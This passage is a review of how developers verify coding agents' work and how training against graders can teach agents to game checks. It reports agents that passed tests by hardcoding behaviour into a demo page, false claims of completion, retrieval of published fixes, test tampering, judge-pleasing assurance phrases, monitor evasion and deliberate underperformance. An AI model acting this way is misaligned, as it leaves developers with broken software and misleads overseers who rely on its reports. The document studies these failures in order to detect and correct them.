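They then built PatchDiff, which searches for tests that separate an agent's patch from the reference patch:

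1. It skips any patch that is identical to the reference apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of function calls from each test to the code that either patch changed. The first function in each chain that isn't itself part of a test becomes a target, and PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets with the shortest chains.
3. It gives a language model both patches, a target function and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass on one version and fail on the other. The model makes ten attempts per target.
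4. If a test fails on both versions, the model gets up to two chances to repair it so that it passes on the reference.
5. It discards tests that reach the changed code by some route other than a target function. It runs each remaining test 20 times per version, and keeps it only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. Aiming tests at the difference between the two versions seems to help. On 133 of the patches, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two general test generators found none. However, the general tools often failed to produce any tests, so the comparison overstates PatchDiff's advantage.

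Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, worked out how the two checks overlap:

| | Failed the full test suite | Passed the full test suite |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff found a difference | 45 | 215 |
| PatchDiff found no difference | 23 | 594 |

PatchDiff therefore missed about a third of the 68 patches that the project's own tests had shown to be faulty. The 594 patches in the last cell passed both checks, but some are probably wrong too.

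### A difference is a question

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand, reading the bug report, the code and the test results. They judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly wrong and 4 to be correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating an ordinary point. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped that check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tried to create such a point.

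In one uncertain case, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, crashed when users saved certain figures to a file. The reference patch and CodeStory's patch both stopped the crash, but only with the reference patch did a reloaded figure still have access to its canvas, the object that draws it. The bug report didn't mention the canvas, so it's unclear from the report whether CodeStory's patch was wrong.

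Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only because the reference contained an unrelated change. For the other two, PatchDiff's tests used inputs for which the program had no defined behaviour.

Wang and colleagues estimated the share of all accepted patches that were wrong by applying the 28.6% to the 260 flagged patches, which gives about 74. Adding the 23 that only the full test suite caught makes 97 out of 877, or about 11%. On that estimate, the three tools' scores were a little over six percentage points too high. The 11% counts every uncertain patch as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%, so the estimate depends more on gaps in the bug reports than on the testing.

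Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 passed the full test suite, and 8 were wrong because the agent added something the reference patch didn't contain. Extra changes deserve particular attention in review, as the mutation results for unneeded code also suggested.

These figures describe older tools, and PatchDiff relied on a small 2024 model, GPT-4o mini. The November 2026 review by Wu and colleagues re-examined 33 earlier studies without running any patches, so it doesn't update the error rate. Wu and colleagues treat the extrapolation to all 877 patches as conditional on how the sample was drawn, and they keep uncertain cases separate instead of labeling them right or wrong. The higher SWE-ABS estimate for later agents also depended on reference patches.

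Human judgement doesn't resolve every difference. In one study that Wu and colleagues reviewed, five professional developers assessed each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. In another, generated tests found differences in 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of those 16 labels were wrong, and the other six differences were false alarms. Differences are therefore worth investigating even in patches that have passed review.

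### False alarms

Many programs have several correct outputs for the same input. If a shop's search page sorts products by price, two products at the same price may be acceptable in either order. Other outputs contain the current time or a random identifier, which differ on every run. The tester can sort the results or remove the timestamps before comparing them, but each such rule also hides some faults. For example, sorting the results would hide a fault in the search page's own sorting.

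Before comparing the old and new versions, the tester can run the old version twice on the same inputs to find noise. Any difference between those two runs comes from something other than the agent's change. The tester can often remove it by fixing the clock and the random seed.

Repeated runs help too, but they can still produce false alarms if the rule for interpreting them is poor. Wu and colleagues point out that PatchDiff's rule is asymmetric, since one version must pass all 20 runs while the other needs to fail only once. Suppose a test fails at random 5% of the time on both versions. It has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs on each version, so the rule will report a difference about 46% of the time (2 × 0.36 × 0.64). Wang and colleagues did not attribute any of their four false alarms to random failures, so tests that fail this way may have been rare.

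### When there is nothing to compare with

When agents are graded on past bugs, their patches can be compared with a reference patch. Wu and colleagues stress that a developer with an unresolved bug has no reference patch and must rely on explicit requirements, existing tests or a maintainer's review. For a new feature, there is also no old version to compare against.

The remaining option is to write the program twice. Engineers have long done this for critical systems and call it *N-version programming*. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could fly safely without the system, so nobody had to decide which program was right. Coding agents now make a second version affordable for ordinary software.

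Differential testing works only if the versions make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They used 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

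The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If they had failed independently, with program i failing at a rate of pᵢ, the probabilities that none failed or exactly one failed in a given case would be

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability of two or more failures is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates Knight and Leveson observed, this formula predicts about 127 such cases in a million. They found 1,255, nearly ten times as many.

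Some of the shared mistakes were subtle errors in geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding gave wrong results in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson also say that people typically make the same mistakes independently when handling boundary conditions, and the shop's limit of 50 is a boundary condition.

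The figure of 1,255 overstates how often a comparison would have missed a fault. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail the same case with different wrong results, which a comparison would reveal.

Coding agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents. It found 429 coincident failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The similarity persisted across agents and programming languages, so using a second company's agent doesn't remove the problem. Wu and colleagues warn against treating different model names as proof of independence, because the models may share training material.

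Separate versions were still useful. When the researchers combined several and took the majority answer, the average number of failures dropped significantly. They also repeatedly traced the shared failures to a few weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought none of the faults shared by their students' programs came from their specification.

A vague request can make agents agree on the wrong program. Suppose the shop's owner writes "free shipping over 50" but means to include orders of exactly 50. If two agents take the words literally, both will write `total > 50`, and their programs will charge the same fee for every order. If one instead reads the phrase as "50 or more", the comparison will show a difference at 50, and the developer can ask the owner which fee is right.

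## Checking that an integration or feature works in the real system

Two versions of a function can give the same output for every input even if the shop never calls either of them. Suppose the owner asks an agent to take card payments through an outside provider, and the agent reports, "Payment integration added, tests pass." Before customers can pay, four things have to be true:

| What has to be true | How to check it | What isn't enough |
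|---|---|---|
| The payment code exists | Read the change | A line in the agent's report |
| The checkout page uses it | Follow a real order through the shop | A successful build |
| It works with the provider's service | Pay through a test account | A passing test with a mock |
| It is in the version customers use | Compare commits | A successful push, or a server that responds |

Each of these needs its own evidence, because it can fail even when everything above it in the table is true.

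### From the change to the page

The developer can start by listing the files the agent changed and finding the lines that implement each part of the request. The list alone isn't enough, because a file appears on it even if the agent only added a function that nothing calls or an import that nothing uses. For example, one agent claimed to have added a tooltip to a chart button, but a search for the tooltip found only the import.

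Reading the change doesn't show whether the agent edited the right part of the program. In another session that Yang and colleagues examined, a user pasted the HTML of a card from the interface, and the agent thought it came from the wrong component. The card's header and badge matched code in a different file.

To find out which code runs, the developer can use the product as a customer would and trace one request. For example, they might place an order under the name "Trace Test 0412", then look for that name in the shop's logs and in the provider's list of payments. The fault probably lies just after the last place where the name appears.

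The developer should check every route a user can take to the feature. One agent added a domain dropdown to one form but missed the separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page. The old controls were valid code, so the build could not reveal the omission. Anyone who opened the page and tried both routes would have seen it.

Tracing also helps when other code overrides the change. The agent that raised a search limit had changed only the default, which applies when a request doesn't specify a limit. The search page always specified 100, which the browser's list of network requests would have shown.

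### Replacing the mock

Suppose the shop's agent wrote this payment function and test:

```python
def charge(total, card, provider):
    return provider.create_payment(amount=total, card=card)

def test_charge():
    provider = Mock()
    provider.create_payment.return_value = "paid"
    assert charge(80, "test card", provider) == "paid"
```

The test passes, but if the provider expects amounts in cents, a customer with an order of 80 will pay 0.80. The mock returns "paid" whatever it receives, so the test can't detect this. Adding an assertion that the amount is 80 wouldn't help, because it would repeat the agent's mistake.

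The plugin started in a test with a mock but hung in use. The test didn't catch this because it never involved the actual services of OpenCode, the coding tool the plugin was for. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the result with the mock and said that start-up in OpenCode still had to be checked. The user would then have known what to test next.

Many payment providers offer test accounts, which process made-up cards without moving money. The developer can place an order of 80 through the shop's checkout page, then look up the payment in the provider's own records. If the code sends the amount as 80 but the provider counts in cents, the shop would show the order as paid, but the provider's records would show a payment of 0.80.

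A *contract test* checks less but is easier to repeat. The contract lists requests and the responses they should produce. For example, a charge with an amount and a valid card should return a payment number. Some tests check that the shop's code sends these requests and handles the responses. Others send the same requests to the real service and check its replies. If the provider renames a field, these tests will fail, while the tests with the mock still pass. The contract could still miss the mistake with cents, because 80 is a valid amount. To catch it, the test would also have to check how much the provider charged.

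An agent's local tests can pass while the required behaviour is missing, even when one team controls both sides of a connection. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of 120 tasks that require changes across software repositories, describes cases in which this happened because the agent's code and the tests it added made the same wrong assumption.

### Finding the delivered version

Git, which most projects use to store their history, gives every commit an identifier. The developer can check whether the commit they tested has the same identifier as the latest commit in the pull request or the version running on the server. Some teams combine several commits when they merge, which creates a new identifier, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the change is missing. After such a merge, the developer has to compare the files.

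This comparison would have caught the mistake made by the agent that reported "Done" after 225 tests passed. The pull request took its changes from the contributor's *fork*, a separate copy of the project, but the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. After the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, the agent pushed to a branch with the expected name, again in the main repository. Both pushes succeeded, but neither changed the pull request. The agent eventually found the fork, pushed the merged code there, and confirmed that the pull request pointed to the right commit.

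A health check can be just as misleading, because an old version of a service may pass it too. In one case, an agent called a live service "deployed and healthy" while the old version was still running. The health check output that seemed to support the claim also included the older commit's identifier, which showed the claim was wrong.

### The removal test

A developer can also disable the new code and see whether anything observable changes. In the shop, they would replace the body of `charge` with a line that does nothing and place another test order. If the shop still marks the order as paid, it has a serious fault, because either the checkout page doesn't use `charge` or the shop doesn't wait for the payment to succeed.

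*SWE Atlas* also emptied functions, but to check whether an agent's tests would fail. Here, the developer empties a function to check whether the product depends on it. Emptying the function is better than deleting its file, because deleting the file could crash any program that imports it, even one that never calls the function.

If the shop falls back on an older payment system when the new one fails, disabling `charge` may change nothing that a customer can see, even though the shop normally uses it. The same happens if the test order doesn't trigger the new code. When something does change, the developer learns that the product uses the code, but not whether the code is correct.

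### Perfect scores for unused libraries

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) used a removal test to examine work with near-perfect scores. They asked agents to rebuild a React table component, with features such as sorting and resizable columns, for Angular, another web framework. The agents had to deliver a library that other developers could build into their own pages.

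The researchers checked the results with 222 tests that operated a table in a browser. A library can't be tested this way until a page uses it, so the tests ran on a demo page. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not the tests' code. Half of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and half used GPT-5.5, all through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool.

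For each run, Ma and colleagues also examined four parts of the library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Agent's access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Could run them, and was told they were not the goal | 6 | 161 to 222 | 2 |
| Could run them, with looser instructions | 6 | 221 or 222 | 5 |

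In the seven affected runs, the agent had written the tested behaviour directly into the demo page. Across the 12 runs with access to the tests, 12 of the 48 parts were in the library but unused, and another 8 were missing from it. A developer who installed one of these libraries would have found such parts untested or missing.

The removal test confirmed this. In one GPT-5.5 run, the researchers emptied the library's column-resizing code, and all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo page had its own copy. In a Claude run with the same overall score, the equivalent change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. The other 17 still passed, so they didn't show that the emptied code had worked. All tests still passed when the researchers emptied any of the 12 unused parts, but some failed when they emptied each of three working parts for comparison.

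Ma and colleagues don't consider this reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed all of them. It would count as reward hacking under a broader definition, since the agents passed the tests without delivering the library they were asked for. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe."

The study had only three runs for each combination of model and instructions, so it can't show how common the problem is. Among the runs with access to the tests, the problem affected five of six for GPT-5.5 and two of six for Claude. The remaining GPT-5.5 run is only one case, but its agent never ran the tests, built a real library and scored 161, much like the agents without access.

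The agents in the runs without access had built no demo page, so the researchers wrote a small one for each library to score those runs. This suggests a better check, in which a developer has someone other than the agent build a page from the delivered library and runs the tests on that page.

### Most tests passed, few assignments finished

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 larger assignments, each set in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts from a brief handoff and has to find the requirements by questioning colleagues and reading the company's records, resolve any conflicts in what it finds, and change a real project. Private tests then check the result. The reference solutions contain nearly 3,000 new lines of code on average, according to a German article on the benchmark, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026).

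The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that fail before the change and should pass after it, but they completed only 7 and 8 of the 101 assignments. Some of this gap arises because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. For example, an agent with a 63% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements would meet all six only about 6% of the time (0.63⁶ ≈ 0.06).

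Missing information explains some of the failed tests but not the low completion rate. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start, their test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither completed more assignments. Most of the extra passes must therefore have come from assignments where something else still failed.

Payment integrations show a similar gap. In *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, Faisal (2026) reports that agents averaged 78.1% on Stripe's benchmark of real payment integrations, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. The lower figure matters more to a shop, which can't use a system that takes payments but mishandles refunds.

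### Unfinished work and false reports

The 63% and 8% figures in *SWE-CoWork* both come from tests, not from the agents' reports, so the gap between them consists entirely of missing or faulty work. False reporting determines how much of this missing or faulty work the developer knows about.

The agent couldn't report some of the missing work because it never learned that the work was required. Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague first, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements its colleagues knew. Cornelißen reports that it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait.

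However, the agent often failed to implement requirements it knew. This accounted for 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement. In 49 runs, the agent stopped with work unfinished.

In its handoff notes, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as completed, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. The agent's record may still have seemed to support these false claims, as it would if the agent had misunderstood a colleague, built the wrong thing and tested it carefully. The figures count requirements, tests and runs, so they can't be combined to show how much of the problem was unfinished work and how much was false reporting.

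In the library study, the kind of failure depended on whether the agent could run the tests. When it couldn't, 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours were missing or wrong. Ma and colleagues call these "honest gaps" because the libraries' low scores revealed the faults; the term doesn't refer to what the agents reported. When the agent could run the tests, nearly all the behaviour existed, but some of it was in the wrong place, and the final messages concealed this. One agent reported "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" but had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Another declared its library complete although three of the four parts were missing.

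Ma and colleagues also count as false a third message, in which the agent listed services for selection, sorting and sizing. This case is less clear because the services existed in the library. The agent had only failed to connect them to the page that the tests checked.

### Costs and rare conditions

Checks on real services can have side effects. A test order might charge a card, email a customer or reserve the last item in stock. A test account avoids most of this, but it may have different keys and settings from the live one. After launch, the shop's owner can check the live account by making one small purchase and refunding it. The provider may change its service later, so contract tests need to run regularly, not only when the shop's code changes.

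Tests that follow a whole order are slow and fail more often for reasons unrelated to the change. If an order passes through five services, each of which responds properly 99% of the time, about 5% of test runs will fail even with correct code (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05). It therefore makes sense to write a few such tests for the most important routes and use faster tests for the details.

Mocks are still useful for testing rare failures that are hard to produce in a real service. Suppose a payment provider charges a card but its reply never reaches the shop. If the shop tries again, the customer may pay twice. A developer can't easily make the real provider lose a reply, but can make a mock do so, preferably one that uses responses copied from the real service.

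A successful trace shows only what happened under the conditions of that request. One agent's session filter didn't run when the current commit contained a checkpoint, and another's index repair didn't run for tables whose keys combined several columns. Someone testing with an ordinary commit or table could have seen the feature work. An early return in the code caused both failures, so a reviewer can look for early returns on the path to the new feature and run the workflow once under each condition that triggers one.

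## What happens when agents are trained against the checks

Developers use these checks to find out what an agent did. AI companies also use them to train agents, and training can teach an agent to satisfy a check without doing the work.

### How a grader comes to reward the report

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. One score often covers the whole attempt, including the final message.

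Suppose the grader reads only the agent's report on the shop's payment integration. An agent that reports success scores 1 whether it finished or stopped halfway, and an agent that admits it stopped halfway scores 0. Training on these scores makes false reports more likely and honest admissions less likely.

A grader that catches some false reports doesn't necessarily solve this. Say it catches a false claim of completion with probability c and scores it −k, and gives an honest admission a score of a. When the work is unfinished, claiming success earns (1 − c) − ck on average, so honesty pays only if

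a > (1 − c) − ck

If the grader catches 70% of false claims, scores the ones it misses 1, and scores both caught claims and admissions of unfinished work 0, an agent averages 0.3 by lying and 0 by being honest. The company can fix this by scoring admissions above 0.3 or by subtracting more than about 0.43 for each caught claim. Admissions must still score less than finished work, or the agent gains nothing by finishing.

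OpenAI has acknowledged that earlier versions of ChatGPT "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task", according to Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI*. Smyth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback improved models' ability to convince evaluators more than it improved their correctness.

### Two explanations for overclaiming

Smyth and colleagues suggest two reasons why agents claimed to have finished reviews that they hadn't. One is *specification gaming*, in which the agent made false claims during training and the grader rewarded them. The other is *goal misgeneralisation*. The training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did the work it reported. The agent could then have learned to report that tasks were finished, rather than to finish them, because both goals would have earned the same scores. The difference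 would appear only later, on tasks that take a lot of work to finish.

Training logs could help to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation, because we would expect the logs to contain false claims with high scores only if the cause is specification gaming.

A company could also retrain the model on the same tasks with a grader that compares each report with the record. If specification gaming causes the overclaiming, it should fall, because the new grader would penalise reports that the old one rewarded. If goal misgeneralisation is the cause, little should change, because the model makes no false reports on those tasks. The company would also have to add longer tasks.

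Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation, but there is some evidence for specification gaming. They report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Researchers at OpenAI also found that, as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task is graded. This is weaker evidence, because a model can think about the grader without lying to it.

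### Four rewards and their weaknesses

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes four kinds of reward that the developers of the Qwen models have used or studied for coding agents.

| Source of the reward | How work can score well without being good |
|---|---|
| Tests from a real bug fix | The agent finds the published fix or interferes with the tests |
| A model that reads a web page's code and screenshots | The agent writes longer code |
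| Users' reactions | The agent exploits errors in a model that predicts those reactions |
| An agent that inspects a whole project | The code looks plausible and the inspector never runs it |

The Qwen Team saw the first two weaknesses during training. It anticipated the third and found the fourth when testing the inspector.

For the test-based reward, the team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. Attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests then passed less often than average. But attempts in which it retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The agent did this in only about 4% of attempts, though reinforcement learning tends to make a successful shortcut more common.

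The team therefore added a monitor that read the log of each attempt and lowered the reward for suspicious shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% without the monitor to 0.56% with it, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a company that looked only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, even though it cheated more.

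The same monitor applied the penalties and measured the improvement, so any shortcut it missed would count as a clean pass. The team reduced this risk by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding the shortcuts they found to the monitor's list. People could provide better evidence of the improvement by reading a sample of the clean passes.

For web pages, the team replaced the judge that read code with one that was also given recordings of a program clicking and typing its way through the page. The agent's code stopped getting longer, and the agent scored higher on unseen tasks.

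The team trained the agent on users' reactions from real sessions, encouraging what it had done before an approval and discouraging what it had done before a rejection. They didn't train a model to predict those reactions, because the agent could learn to exploit that model's errors. On tasks that the agent still failed, a model judge's score for communication rose by 26.5%. This is promising, though clearer messages aren't necessarily more truthful.

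About 77% of users' reactions were neutral, and the method trains the agent to imitate its own work in those cases. If a user believes a false report and moves on, the agent could learn to write more reports like it.

The project inspector often read code without running it, and it sometimes repaired a bug before scoring the project or excused a failing test. It picked the best of up to four projects 57.9% of the time at first and 67.4% with better instructions, but only 59.6% with an even longer set of rules. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve, so companies have to keep updating their checks.

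### Training tasks that accept wrong fixes

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 could write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. For 11 tasks (22.4%), it produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference patch. One of these patches set a database's encryption variables only for the exact file names in the test.

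The first version of the audit, in June 2026, gave a rate of 28.6%. Rajan later found that three of the 14 tasks it had counted could be passed only with the correct fix.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as an exploit. It rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when the attacker was Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models saw part of the reference patch, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%. Some patches differed from the reference only in situations that the bug report didn't mention. If those patches don't count as exploits, the 22.4% falls to 8.2% and the 57.8% to 21.8%.

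Rajan also looked for wrong fixes in data already used for training. The open coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 sessions whose patches passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference, and 19.4% behaved differently from it in a case that the bug report described. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong. Similar audits of two other datasets found rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. One wrong patch checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a table.

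Only models made these judgements, and two reviewers disagreed about many of the cases. Still, the result shows that training data can present a wrong fix, and whatever the agent said about it, as a success. Rajan makes no claim about how this affects the trained model, and cites one experiment on short programming problems in which weak tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points.

Repairing the tests is harder than it looks. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the reference patch. In one run, a model judge marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

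### Assurances that raise the score

A model can also learn to add text that makes its output sound successful. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates computers for training agents. Given an agent's command, it predicts what a real terminal, website or phone would return. During training, a judge scored the predictions for qualities such as accuracy and realism.

The simulator learned to add assurances to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

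In response, the developers based part of the reward on programs that check the prediction, and required exact matches wherever the correct output was predictable. They also hid the simulator's reasoning from the judge so that any praise in it couldn't affect the score.

A similar judge could reward a coding agent for the same sort of sentence, although the simulator was not reporting on its own work to a user. An agent trained inside a faulty simulator might also see success messages after commands that would have failed in a real environment.

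*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a related case in which a program rewrote an agent's instructions to improve the agent's score from an LLM judge. The new instructions made the agent start every explanation with stock phrases full of words the judge scored highly. The scores rose, although the phrases added nothing to the explanations.

This does not work on every judge. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, although more structured attacks won more often.

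### Rewarding admissions of failure

Smyth and colleagues say OpenAI tried to correct o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. They cite the system card for GPT-5, o3's successor, so OpenAI may have applied this training to GPT-5.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 offers its best coding performance yet* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the rate of deception in representative conversations fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5. When a question referred to an image that wasn't there, o3 made up an answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The models differ in other ways too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the training.

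The later GPT-5.6 models left at least one file unopened in 219 of 300 OverclaimBench reviews, and 205 of those 219 reports (93.6%) were misleading. Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem, because the pressure to appear finished exists throughout training.

However, the 93.6% doesn't show that OpenAI's training failed, because Smyth and colleagues did not test o3 or GPT-5, so there is no earlier score to compare it with. GPT-5.6 might have been worse without the training, or later training might have weakened the effect of that training.

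The tasks also differed, as OpenAI rewarded agents for admitting that they couldn't do impossible tasks, whereas every review in OverclaimBench was possible. An agent could learn to admit that it can't do a task without learning to admit that it skipped part of one. Such uneven learning is plausible, since in a study by MacDiarmid and others, cited by Smyth and colleagues, safety training removed misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not when the model worked as an agent.

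The 93.6% also includes 99 reports that only failed to mention the gap. Explicit false claims are closer to the behaviour that OpenAI was trying to correct, and only 48.4% of the incomplete reviews contained one. OpenAI's figures for ordinary work are far lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the most common misbehaviour in OpenAI's chart affected about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from the company's employees.

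To measure the effect of the training, OpenAI would have to test two versions of a model that differ only in that training on both impossible tasks and long, tedious ones.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second report, called a *confession*, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the main answer's score. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing the reward for cheating.

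Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Taken literally, this is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the model would have failed to confess a higher percentage of its misbehaviour.

One experiment deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The judge accepted more and more wrong answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

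Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* how the same weak judge could reward cheating in a task but honesty in the confession. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating then gets more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an honest admission can point to the exact line that cheats, so the judge will accept it more often.

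This argument is weaker when nobody can easily verify the admission or a denial is convincing. A claim that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the work itself, and a more capable model may be better at predicting which lies will succeed.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to say so clearly after training. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid scoring too well. It often admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't say why it had given them.

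Confessions also don't stop the misbehaviour, and a model can't confess a mistake it doesn't realise it made. In the shop, an agent that misread "50 or more" would probably confess nothing. A model may also answer honestly about the rules it was asked to review without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about.

An alternative is to monitor the model's written reasoning, which can reveal such problems. But OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Confessions may have an advantage because they still worked in OpenAI's tests when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

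Later work suggests that the training matters as well as the separate report. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a structured self-report that a prompt requested in the same reply as the answer, with no special training. The self-report mirrored the prose beside it, so a developer who just adds an "honest status" field to the agent's instructions may get the same false claim twice.

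*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the separation further by training honest self-reporting in a small add-on that stays off while the model does its ordinary work. This training can't make the model worse at the task or its ordinary reports more honest.

### Choosing what to train on

A company can keep some checks out of training and use them to find out whether the others still work. OpenAI did this in the word-count experiment, where a stronger evaluator showed that the answers were getting worse while the weak judge's scores were rising. Smyth and colleagues have similarly kept their test folders unpublished so that future models can't train on them.

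However, a check kept out of training can't directly correct the agent. The Qwen Team's monitor improved behaviour because it affected the reward. But Rajan cites studies in which models learned to evade monitors during training, so a company that trains against one monitor needs another way to measure the result. The experiments support using an independent measure, but they don't show which checks a company should keep out of training.

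Scoring the report separately from the task removes the agent's incentive to hide a failure to protect its task score. OpenAI has tested this for confessions. Smyth and colleagues propose comparing ordinary reports with the full record to evaluate whether training has made them more accurate. They did not test using that comparison as a training reward.

FaithDetector could supply such a score, but its published accuracy was measured on agents that had not been trained against it. Judges can also do worse on new material even when no agent has been trained against them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. Scripts would be safer for the claims they can settle.

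A separate score for honesty also leaves the reward for cheating in place, so the company still has to repair the tests that accepted the wrong work.

If the report's score penalises only overclaiming, an agent can avoid the penalty by writing "this may be incomplete, please check everything" every time. The score therefore has to penalise needless hedging too. One way is to have the agent state a probability p that the task is complete, then deduct (p − y)², where y is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't. If the true probability is q, the average deduction is

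q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The average penalty is smallest when p = q, so an agent does best by reporting the true probability. If the work has a 90% chance of being complete, the average penalty is 0.09 for reporting 90%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.10 for reporting 100%. Claiming certainty adds only 0.01 here, so a company worried mainly about overclaiming might choose a rule that penalizes confident errors more heavily.

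OpenAI's confession experiments tested part of this idea, because the grader scored the accuracy of the whole analysis rather than simply rewarding admissions. When the model had behaved well, it usually either said so or didn't mention any misbehaviour, both before and after training. Penalising both false claims and unnecessary warnings in coding agents' ordinary reports is still only a proposal. A trial would have to count both, because an agent that hedged every report would appear to overclaim less.
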